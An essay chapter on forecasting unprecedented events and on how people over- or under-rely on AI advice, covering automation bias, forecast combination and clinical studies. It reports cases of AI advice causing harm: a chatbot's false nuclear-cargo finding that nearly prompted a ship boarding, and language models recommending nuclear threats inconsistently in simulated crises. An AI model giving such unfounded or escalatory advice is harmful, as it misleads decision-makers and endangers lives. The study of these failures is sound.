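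A long list of possible events will probably include some that happen, just by chance. If a company lists 500 unrelated events that each have a 1% chance of happening this year, about five will happen on average, and the chance that at least one happens is over 99%. The company can then truthfully advertise that it foresaw that event. Vague entries, such as "unrest in a major city", make a match even more likely.

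Hindsight also makes signals look clearer than they were. In *Using WeChat, a Chinese Social Media App, for Early Detection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked back at how often words related to the virus had appeared on the app from mid-November 2019, including "Feidian", the Chinese word for SARS, a related disease. In *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched an archive of outbreak reports for pneumonia in China before the official announcement. Both teams already knew the disease, the country and the month. An analyst in November 2019 would have had to watch thousands of words in many countries, and some words are always becoming more common without anything significant following. Researchers could check how often such false signals occur by running the same search on other cities and winters.

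A fair test would have each scanner submit a dated list before the test period begins. All lists would have the same length, and each entry would need a probability, a deadline and a rule for settling it. After the period ends, a panel that had not seen the lists would choose the most important surprises, and judges would look for matches without knowing who had written each list. Human scanners and a simple baseline, such as last year's list, would follow the same rules. Evaluators would also record how much time people spent investigating listed events that did not occur.

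Zhou and colleagues do part of this by fixing a cutoff date, scoring only the top ten guesses and requiring a strict match. But they left out categories in which they had found no valid signal, so their scores don't measure whether a system reports nothing when it should. None of these benchmarks meets all the conditions. A live test would also take years to collect enough surprises, because a difference between three hits and two out of ten could easily be luck.

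### Planning without naming the event

Planners can also prepare for consequences that many events share, as Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden have done. Suppose 20 unrelated kinds of disaster could each cut off a hospital's electricity, and each has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. None looks urgent alone, but the chance of at least one that year is 9.5%. A planner can estimate that figure from past power cuts without listing the causes, and a backup generator will also work in a disaster that nobody has thought of.

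Other governments keep their plans flexible. At the National Academies workshop, Santamaria described how Spain is working out how to switch its factories to whatever a crisis requires, instead of stockpiling for specific events. This avoids paying for supplies that may never be useful, but factories take time to convert, so the supplies would not be available on the first day. Denmark has a "Pandora Cell", a group of experts who work out how a crisis could get worse and give crisis managers three to five specific problems to watch for.

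Robust decision-making, a method from the RAND Corporation, starts with the available plans instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most futures to one that does best in the most likely future. A common measure is regret, which is a plan's loss in a given future minus the loss under the best plan for that future.

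In the table, a town can afford one of three plans. The losses are invented, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | New flu | Flood | Long power cut | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of flu drugs | 20 (0) | 100 (90) | 100 (70) | 90 |
| Flood wall | 100 (80) | 10 (0) | 100 (70) | 80 |
| Generators, spare beds and trained staff | 50 (30) | 50 (40) | 30 (0) | 40 |

The general plan is the best choice only for a power cut, but its worst regret is half that of the flood wall. It would probably also help in a disaster not listed in the table. A good forecast could still change the decision. If flu has more than a two-thirds chance of being the next disaster, and the other two are equally likely, the flu drugs have a lower average loss.

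Analysts using this method still need imagination to choose which futures to test. Describing those futures by their effects, such as a month without power, leaves fewer gaps than describing them by cause. General reserves also cost money every year and are tempting to cut when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

Actions that officials can soon undo are useful when a signal is weak. Under the cost-loss rule, they need less evidence because a mistake does less harm. By 8 January 2020, the heading of ProMED's post mentioned surveillance in Hong Kong and an alert from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials could have ended both with little harm done if the illness had proved minor.

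AI can help by drafting scenarios for planners to test. The British government already uses scenarios this way, and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes its scenarios as tools for stress-testing policy, "not predictions". But a scenario planner, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, argues that the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. If an AI system did all the work, decision-makers might lose practice at imagining what could happen.

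### Were these events unforeseeable?

Some people argue that someone had already identified most unprecedented events as risks. Others hold that such events are unforeseeable in principle, so looking for them is a waste of money. The Covid-19 pandemic supports the first view. Valentin and colleagues count it as the third coronavirus outbreak in two decades, and in 2018 WHO had put "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, on its list of research priorities. A chapter of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) is titled "Despite warnings, the world was not prepared".

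How foreseeable an event looks depends on how precisely people describe it. Many experts expected a pandemic from a respiratory virus, but nobody had listed a new coronavirus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019. The broad description was enough to justify buying masks and planning for crowded hospitals, but not to decide when to close an airport. Any event is unprecedented if described in enough detail, so the claim that unprecedented events are unforeseeable is partly true by definition.

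The opposing claim, that someone saw the event coming, is also too easy to satisfy. Thousands of experts publish warnings, so someone will have warned of almost any disaster that happens, and of many that never do. Decision-makers need to know beforehand which warnings to take seriously. Past frequencies may not help much with that, since Forethought's *Design sketches* points out that base rates help least on some of the most important questions.

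Planners can roughly estimate the probability that the next event will be of a new kind, using a method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of past events. If a country has had 50 emergencies, and six were the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 6/50, or 12%. The estimate would be higher if planners counted each virus as a separate kind than if they counted all pandemics as one. The method assumes that new kinds of emergency will keep appearing at the same rate, so the estimate will be too low if new technology makes new kinds appear more often.

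## How people use AI advice in practice

Good advice helps only if people follow it at the right times. In the Nevada sepsis case, the charge nurse trusted the alert, and Adam Hart overruled the resulting treatment for the same patient. Psychologists and computer scientists have spent decades testing when people follow or overrule advice and how often they choose well.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

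*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) measures reliance by comparing a person's answers before and after the AI gives its advice. How to interpret a kept or changed answer depends on whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were correct.

| First judgment | AI advice | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
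| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | No switch needed | Reliance can't be measured |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | No switch needed | Reliance can't be measured |

When the person and the AI agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have given that answer anyway. Some studies define over-reliance and under-reliance more broadly than others, so their rates are not always comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), for example, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of right advice as under-reliance.

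Suppose an AI system is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 750. Both are right in 650 cases, only the AI in 200, only the doctor in 100, and neither in 50. Let *a* be the share of the 200 cases in which the doctor switches to the AI's correct answer, and *s* the share of the 100 cases in which the doctor sticks to a correct answer against the AI. If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI shares, and they don't find the right answer when both start out wrong, then

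correct decisions = 650 + 200*a* + 100*s*

A doctor who switches in 80% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, has an *a* of 0.8 and an *s* of 0.2 and gets 830 cases right, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the AI alone. A doctor who switches in 90% of the disagreements where the AI is right, but only half of those where it is wrong, gets 880 right, more than either the doctor or the AI alone.

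Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this last result synergy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Under the same assumptions, synergy requires the doctor's correct overrides of the AI to outnumber the harmful ones. The second doctor makes 50 correct overrides and 20 harmful ones, while the first makes 20 correct and 40 harmful.

### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, first drew attention in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges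 contradicted, its users took the action about two-thirds of the time.

Experts also follow wrong AI advice, although experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested diagnostic categories that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

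Training in the use of AI does not seem to prevent people from being misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave AI-trained doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice did not. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may have arisen because the first group lacked good advice on the difficult cases, not because the errors misled them.

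### Rejecting advice after an error

People can also give up on a good advisor too soon. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done, based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made similar mistakes.

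Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice, and guessed again. The advice was identical, but some participants heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far the guess moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

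In one experiment, people moved on average 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 70 kilograms and was then advised 80 would move to 74.5 with an algorithm's advice and to 73 with other people's. In a later experiment, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

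The findings are compatible, because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm fail, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform were also willing to use it. People seem to start out willing to trust an algorithm and then react strongly to its errors. The alternative also matters, since people more readily choose an algorithm over a stranger's judgment than over their own.

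A strong reaction to an error can be reasonable. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is the less accurate one. If its first 20 answers are right instead, the odds are over 3,000 to 1 that it is the more accurate one, and a single error after that should hardly change anyone's mind.

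*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from 16 systems with obscure nicknames. In one part of the game, an AI could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose its team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of a game. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI.

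Muting AIs helped eight of the nine teams, which together captured 79% of the points available with perfect foresight. The remaining team was strong and muted its AIs too readily. In 73% of cases, teams muted an AI later than was ideal, often after it had already lost them points. In another 18%, they muted too early, by an average of almost ten questions, or about half a game. Over-reliance was therefore more common in this part of the game, but under-reliance was more extreme when it happened.

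### Whether people and AI do better together

In the largest review of such experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results from very different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

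When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting a bad answer. Combinations lost accuracy in decision tasks and seemed to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

A trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fits this pattern, as doctors made little use of a model that diagnosed better than they did. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional sources.

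Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used AI systems that are now old, but newer work supports its main point. In seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a strong AI can reduce the chance of synergy because people stop correcting it. A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. Suppose the AI in the earlier example improves until it is right in 970 cases. There might then be 15 cases where only the doctor is right and 235 where only the AI is. Even if the doctor corrected the AI in all 15, the pair would beat the AI alone only if the doctor wrongly overrode it in fewer than 15 of the 235, or about 6%.

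Campagner's team also found that synergy can survive some automation bias if the person and the AI make different mistakes. The organisers of the trivia tournament made this likely by writing questions that were hard for both sides but in different ways. The AI systems ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy, so none was dominant. The teams did better with AI than either side did alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer when neither the players nor the AIs had it at first.

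That result is evidence of what expert groups can achieve when they have time to talk and a reason to care about the score. It is weaker evidence of how a tired nurse, working alone, would respond to an alarm. The AI systems were also built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a stronger system might leave the players with fewer errors to correct.

### Forecasters with an AI assistant

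Two forecasting studies seem to point in opposite directions. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people answer forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One group's assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster, and another's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy, by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

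Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped almost as much as the good one. One unusual question strongly affected this comparison, and without it the good assistant was clearly ahead. The biased assistant still helped, perhaps because people used its facts and arguments without accepting its numbers, or because answering its questions made them think harder.

The other study is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), by Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan with Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so neither people nor models could know the results. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the money the projects went on to raise. The human judges, who included 346 managers and three trained investors, had correlations ranging from 0.04 to 0.45. Adding human judgment to the best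 model's forecasts made them less accurate.

The 24–28% figure comes from comparing people who had a good assistant with people who did not, while the Michigan result comes from comparing an AI working with people to the AI alone. Both results can be true of the same forecasters. Suppose people alone have a Brier score of 0.24, people with an assistant score 0.18, and the assistant alone scores 0.15. The assistant then improves people's scores by 25%, even though their involvement makes the forecasts 20% worse than the assistant's own.

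The gap in skill between the people and the AI also differs. The Kickstarter judges were far less accurate than the best model, and the 2024 review's findings suggest that combining the two would reduce accuracy in such cases. Metaculus's Pros are now about as accurate as a team of the best bots, so combining them is more likely to help if they make mistakes on different questions. Neither study tested whether they do. The 991-person trial is more relevant to an official who would otherwise forecast alone, although it used ordinary participants and a model that is now old. The Michigan result is more relevant to an organisation that could use the AI's forecast directly.

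### Time pressure and rare errors

Time pressure leaves people less time to check AI advice but also worsens the decisions they make without it, so it can make following the AI either more dangerous or more sensible. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They found that a time limit changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful, and that people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who did not. A design that works well in an unhurried test may therefore fail in an emergency department, but logic puzzles are too unlike emergency care for the study to show how large the effect would be there.

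Rare errors are hard to catch because people get little practice. If an advisor is wrong once in 500 cases and a user sees 20 cases a day, the user will see an error about once every 25 working days. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects such as tools in images of cluttered bags. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone checking a reliable advisor faces a similar search, though the experiment did not involve AI. With alarms for rare events, the usual problem is instead alarm fatigue, where people get so many false alarms that they start to ignore them.

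AI advice can also distort people's sense of how rare something is. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever, with advice from two versions of an AI tool. One version was trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many dengue cases, as a tool built during an outbreak might be. People often neglect base rates even without AI, and the skewed tool made this worse. It also left participants less able to judge when to rely on the advice, while the balanced tool helped them improve over time. The sample was small and the participants were not doctors, but the finding is worrying for hospitals that face a new crisis with tools trained during the last one.

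### Explanations, and deciding first

Developers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when the AI's reasoning is bad, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vaccaro's team found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

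In the trivia tournament, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But quotations and superficial similarity to the question also swayed them, even though coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs of a correct answer. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing between them by the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance.

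Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of slowing people down: making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. In their study of 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants also liked the designs less, so hospital staff might click through them if they were introduced.

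Deciding before seeing AI advice may also cause some under-reliance, because people become attached to their answer. On the tournament's bonus questions, every trivia team had to give a first answer, then saw two AI suggestions and made a final decision. Teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of opportunities, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7%. When one of the two AIs repeated the team's own wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Strong teams were especially prone to this. No teams saw the advice first, so the tournament cannot show how much of the under-reliance came from committing to an answer.

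The evidence for these remedies is mixed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an attempt to improve reliance worked, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 had novices as participants. The trivia players, who were experts, improved with practice, and the share of bonus questions they got wrong fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

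### The Chinese ship

An unchecked AI answer can spread through an organisation. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that its author had used AI.

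CNN's account, as summarized in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, rests on anonymous sources. Four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two sources, who may be among those four, said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the information about the ship's manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgment.

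According to these sources, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the intelligence on the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

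The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the analyst misidentified the cargo, while other accounts say the chatbot did, so it is unclear which was to blame. The error looks like automation bias, but that would require the analyst to have had a chance to judge the cargo independently, and the analyst may never have formed an opinion before asking the chatbot.

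The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from, but the officials who read the finished report did not, so they could not decide how far to trust the AI. Several people were involved before anyone boarded the ship, but only those who checked what the report was based on could correct the error.

A claim this unusual also needed stronger evidence than a routine one. As with tests for rare diseases, most flags for such a rare cargo would probably be false even if the chatbot seldom misread a manifest. A flag might justify having a second analyst read the manifest, but not sending an armed party onto a Chinese vessel.

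In explaining the false warning, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, and that officials described no single standard for verifying what it produces. These are the sources' impressions, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted intelligence reports are wrong or how their error rate compares with that of reports analysts write alone.

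### What hurricane specialists do differently

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center work under time pressure with advice from computer models, and a mistake can cost lives. They find out quickly whether the advice was good. They issue a new forecast every six hours while a storm is active, and they can check a 12-hour forecast against the storm's actual position as soon as the 12 hours have passed. A ten-day storm gives them about 40 forecasts to check. After each season, the centre publishes the errors of its own forecasts alongside those of the main models.

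*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and feedback is good enough to learn them. Hurricane tracks come close to meeting both conditions. A specialist can learn that a model tends to predict a storm's path correctly but underestimate its peak winds, as AI ensembles did in 2025, and rely on it only for the path. Specialists also compare several models, so they can spot an outlying forecast before the storm has moved. It isn't reasonable to drop a model with a long record after one bad forecast or to stop checking it after one good one.

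Feedback on forty forecasts of one storm teaches specialists less than feedback on forty separate storms would, because forecasts of the same storm tend to share the same errors. Few specialists have seen a model forecast a storm stronger than any on record, and they could not tell from a model's good results on ordinary storms whether it would fail on such a storm.

Intelligence agencies could copy part of this practice by recording each AI classification and comparing it with whatever inspectors later find. They would learn more slowly, because inspectors don't open the containers on most ships.

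## How much a decision-maker should defer

The officials who nearly sent armed personnel onto the Chinese ship had to judge what it was carrying and decide whether to board it. A decision-maker can adopt an advisor's probability in place of their own (belief deference) or do what the advisor recommends (action deference), and an advisor may deserve trust on one but not the other.

Action deference requires much more of the advisor. A good recommendation depends on what would happen under each possible action, which takes causal knowledge, and on how much the decision-maker cares about each result. Decision theorists combine the two as

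value of action *a* = Σ *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) × *U*(*o*)

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, and *U*(*o*) is how good or bad that outcome is.

Suppose a flood advisor gives a 10% chance that a river will reach a hospital with 200 frail patients tonight. If the flood comes and they are still there, about 30 will die, so staying would lead to three deaths on average. Moving them is the better choice if the journey would kill 1% of them, or two patients, but not if it would kill 2%, or four. The advisor's record on rivers is no evidence of how dangerous the journey is. Even if the figures were agreed, the hospital's director might refuse to cause two likely deaths to avoid an unlikely 30, and no forecasting record can settle whether that is right.

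Telling the Future argues that decision-makers need more than a single probability. They also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would change its chances and what the alternatives are. An official can therefore accept an AI's forecast and reject its plan, or doubt the forecast and still follow the plan. For example, an official who doubts an AI's forecast of a 10% chance of flooding may still follow its advice to fill sandbags, because that would be worth doing even at 2%.

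### What language models recommend in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. On the escalation prompts, a model's five answers all agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of those prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might give a very different answer.

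Models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of escalation responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since the models' reasoning often drew on a country's stated policies. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

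The scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered them, so the study can't show that the models advise worse than people. The multiple-choice format also made the advice blunter than it might otherwise be. When a sample of prompts included "None of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and proposed conditional cooperation each time they did. Asking a model the same question several times is an easy check, but agreement does not make the advice safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

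In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Deadlines changed the results. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six games without a deadline and two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. These are very few games, and the models were playing to win, not advising a leader. Still, anyone who wants urgent advice from a model should first test it under a deadline.

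Irrelevant details can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one side has nuclear weapons and wins outright by launching them. Jensen and colleagues report that when only the language of the prompt varied, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A change of language should not change the advice, though the game can't show how often a model would recommend a strike in reality, because its rules reward launching.

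A model's forecasting record is a poor reason to follow its recommendations in a military crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that speed and a lack of emotion, which people often count among AI's strengths, may be weaknesses in such a crisis.

### Combining a human forecast with an AI forecast

Belief deference can be partial, because a decision-maker can average the AI's forecast with a person's. In 1969, the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for averaging two forecasts. Their rule assumes both forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average.

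Let the human's typical error be *σ*ₕ, the AI's be *σ*ₐ, and the correlation between their errors be *ρ*. If the human's forecast gets weight *w* and the AI's gets 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combination is

*w*²*σ*ₕ² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*ₐ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ

This is smallest when

*w* = (*σ*ₐ² − *ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ) / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₐ² − 2*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ)

Suppose a human and an AI each forecast how many thousands of people will need shelter, and the human's typical error is 1.5 and the AI's is 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the human's weight in the combined forecast is (1 − 0.45)/(2.25 + 1 − 0.9), or about 23%.

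| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the human | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | −4% | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives the human's forecast a weight of −4%. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that in general both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger, which here is 0.67. Applying the negative weight would move the combined forecast slightly away from the human's, but the gain is so small that a sensible user would adopt the AI's forecast unchanged.

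A less accurate person is useful only if their mistakes are different enough from the AI's. An expert who sees the AI's forecast first, or reads only the articles the AI was given, will tend to make the same mistakes. That is another reason to collect the human forecast before showing anyone the AI's. The correlation between their errors matters less when the two are about equally accurate. The course notes *Combination of Forecasts* show that equally accurate forecasts each get half the weight, whatever the correlation.

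### Why weights from normal times can mislead

The formula requires error sizes and a correlation that nobody knows exactly. Claeskens and colleagues show that estimating the weights usually adds error, which can make "optimal" weights worse than a plain average. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, with fewer than about nine past cases, the estimated weight would be so uncertain that the combination would, on average, be no better than the AI alone. But a plain average can also do worse than the AI alone, and in this example it does slightly worse, with a typical error of 1.02.

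A crisis can reverse the best weights for the AI's and the human's forecasts. Suppose the AI's typical error rises from 1 to 3 because conditions no longer resemble its training data, while the human's rises only from 1.5 to 2. If the correlation between their errors stays at 0.3, the human should get 77% of the weight. A decision-maker who still gives the human the old 23% will have a typical error of 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the plain average or the human alone, and 1.9 for the new best weights. The correlation may also rise, because in the first hours everyone relies on the same few reports.

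Research on economic forecasts gives conflicting advice about how to combine forecasts after a sudden change. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) found that learned weights beat equal weights in only about half of cases after 2019, possibly because of the COVID-19 recession, and suggested using equal weights until more data arrive. But in a simulation with sudden breaks, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) found equal weights less robust than weights based on recent results.

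The two are consistent if timing explains the difference. Weights based on recent results can adapt only after some outcomes are known, and in the first hours of a crisis there are none. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, warns that even once there are outcomes, using too short a period makes the weights noisy. It seems reasonable to start near equal weights and adjust them as outcomes arrive, unless there is a clear reason to think one of the forecasters has stopped working.

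### When an override helps

The first argument for almost complete deference is that if the AI has been more accurate, a person who overrules it usually replaces a better forecast with a worse one. Human judgment also varies for reasons unrelated to the case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which the share of healthy mammograms that 197 radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

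Campagner and colleagues reported how overrides turned out in seven clinical studies. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who kept their own answer against the AI's were right only 39% to 49% of the time and would have done better to defer. In the other three, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate, those who kept their own answer were right 59% to 83% of the time. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and none took place in a crisis.

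The usual argument for keeping human judgment relies on an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula gives a professor a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The catheter that Adam Hart noticed is the medical equivalent of the broken leg.

But people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of ordinary yes-or-no cases and always wrong in broken-leg cases. A person spots 90% of the broken legs but also overrides the AI in 5% of ordinary cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

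| | 10 broken-leg cases | 200 broken-leg cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected in broken-leg cases | 9 | 180 |
| Errors corrected by luck in ordinary cases | 5 | 4 |
| Right answers spoiled | 45 | 36 |
| Net effect of overriding | 31 more errors | 148 fewer errors |

The person's judgment is equally good in both columns, but overriding the AI does harm in normal times and a great deal of good in a crisis that makes exceptions common. An organisation can reduce the harm by asking anyone who overrides the AI to name a fact the AI did not have, such as "she is on dialysis". A feeling that the AI is wrong would not be enough. If there is time, someone can also add the fact and run the system again.

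The public needs someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, but that person can do both without overriding the forecast, so accountability is a weaker reason to override than it first appears. A minister can answer for choosing a well-tested system and following it, just as they can for relying on an engineer's report. But it would be unfair to blame a nurse for failing to catch an error that nobody in her position could have seen.

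Loss of skill is a stronger reason to limit deference. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

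Such a loss can lead to further loss. If the human's typical error in the shelter example grows from 1.5 to 2, their best weight drops from 23% to about 11%. The organisation then has even less reason to ask them, so they are out of practice when the AI fails. Forecasting regularly without AI would keep people in practice and provide the records needed to set the weights.

### How the case for deference varies with the event

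Deferring to a forecasting system is easiest to justify when the kind of event is familiar and only its timing is unforeseen. The system has data on many similar cases, an organisation can check its calibration, and it rarely lacks a fact that would overturn its forecast. A hospital or grid operator should normally adopt the forecast unless someone can name such a fact.

A decision-maker has less reason to defer to an AI forecast during a record-breaking event, but intuition is a poor replacement because nobody on duty has seen such an event either. A meteorologist who thinks a cyclone may be stronger than any in the AI's training data should give more weight to a physics-based model and prepare for a wider range of strengths.

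People have the most to add when an event happens in a place they know but where the AI has no track record. In a flood, a resident may know which bridge collects debris, while the AI's good record comes from other valleys. An expert who has just flown in lacks this local knowledge. For someone who has it, giving their judgment and the AI's equal weight is a reasonable start until there is a local record.

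If an event is not on a forecasting system's list, there is no forecast to defer to. People who notice something odd, as doctors in Wuhan did, need permission to investigate without waiting for confirmation from a system.

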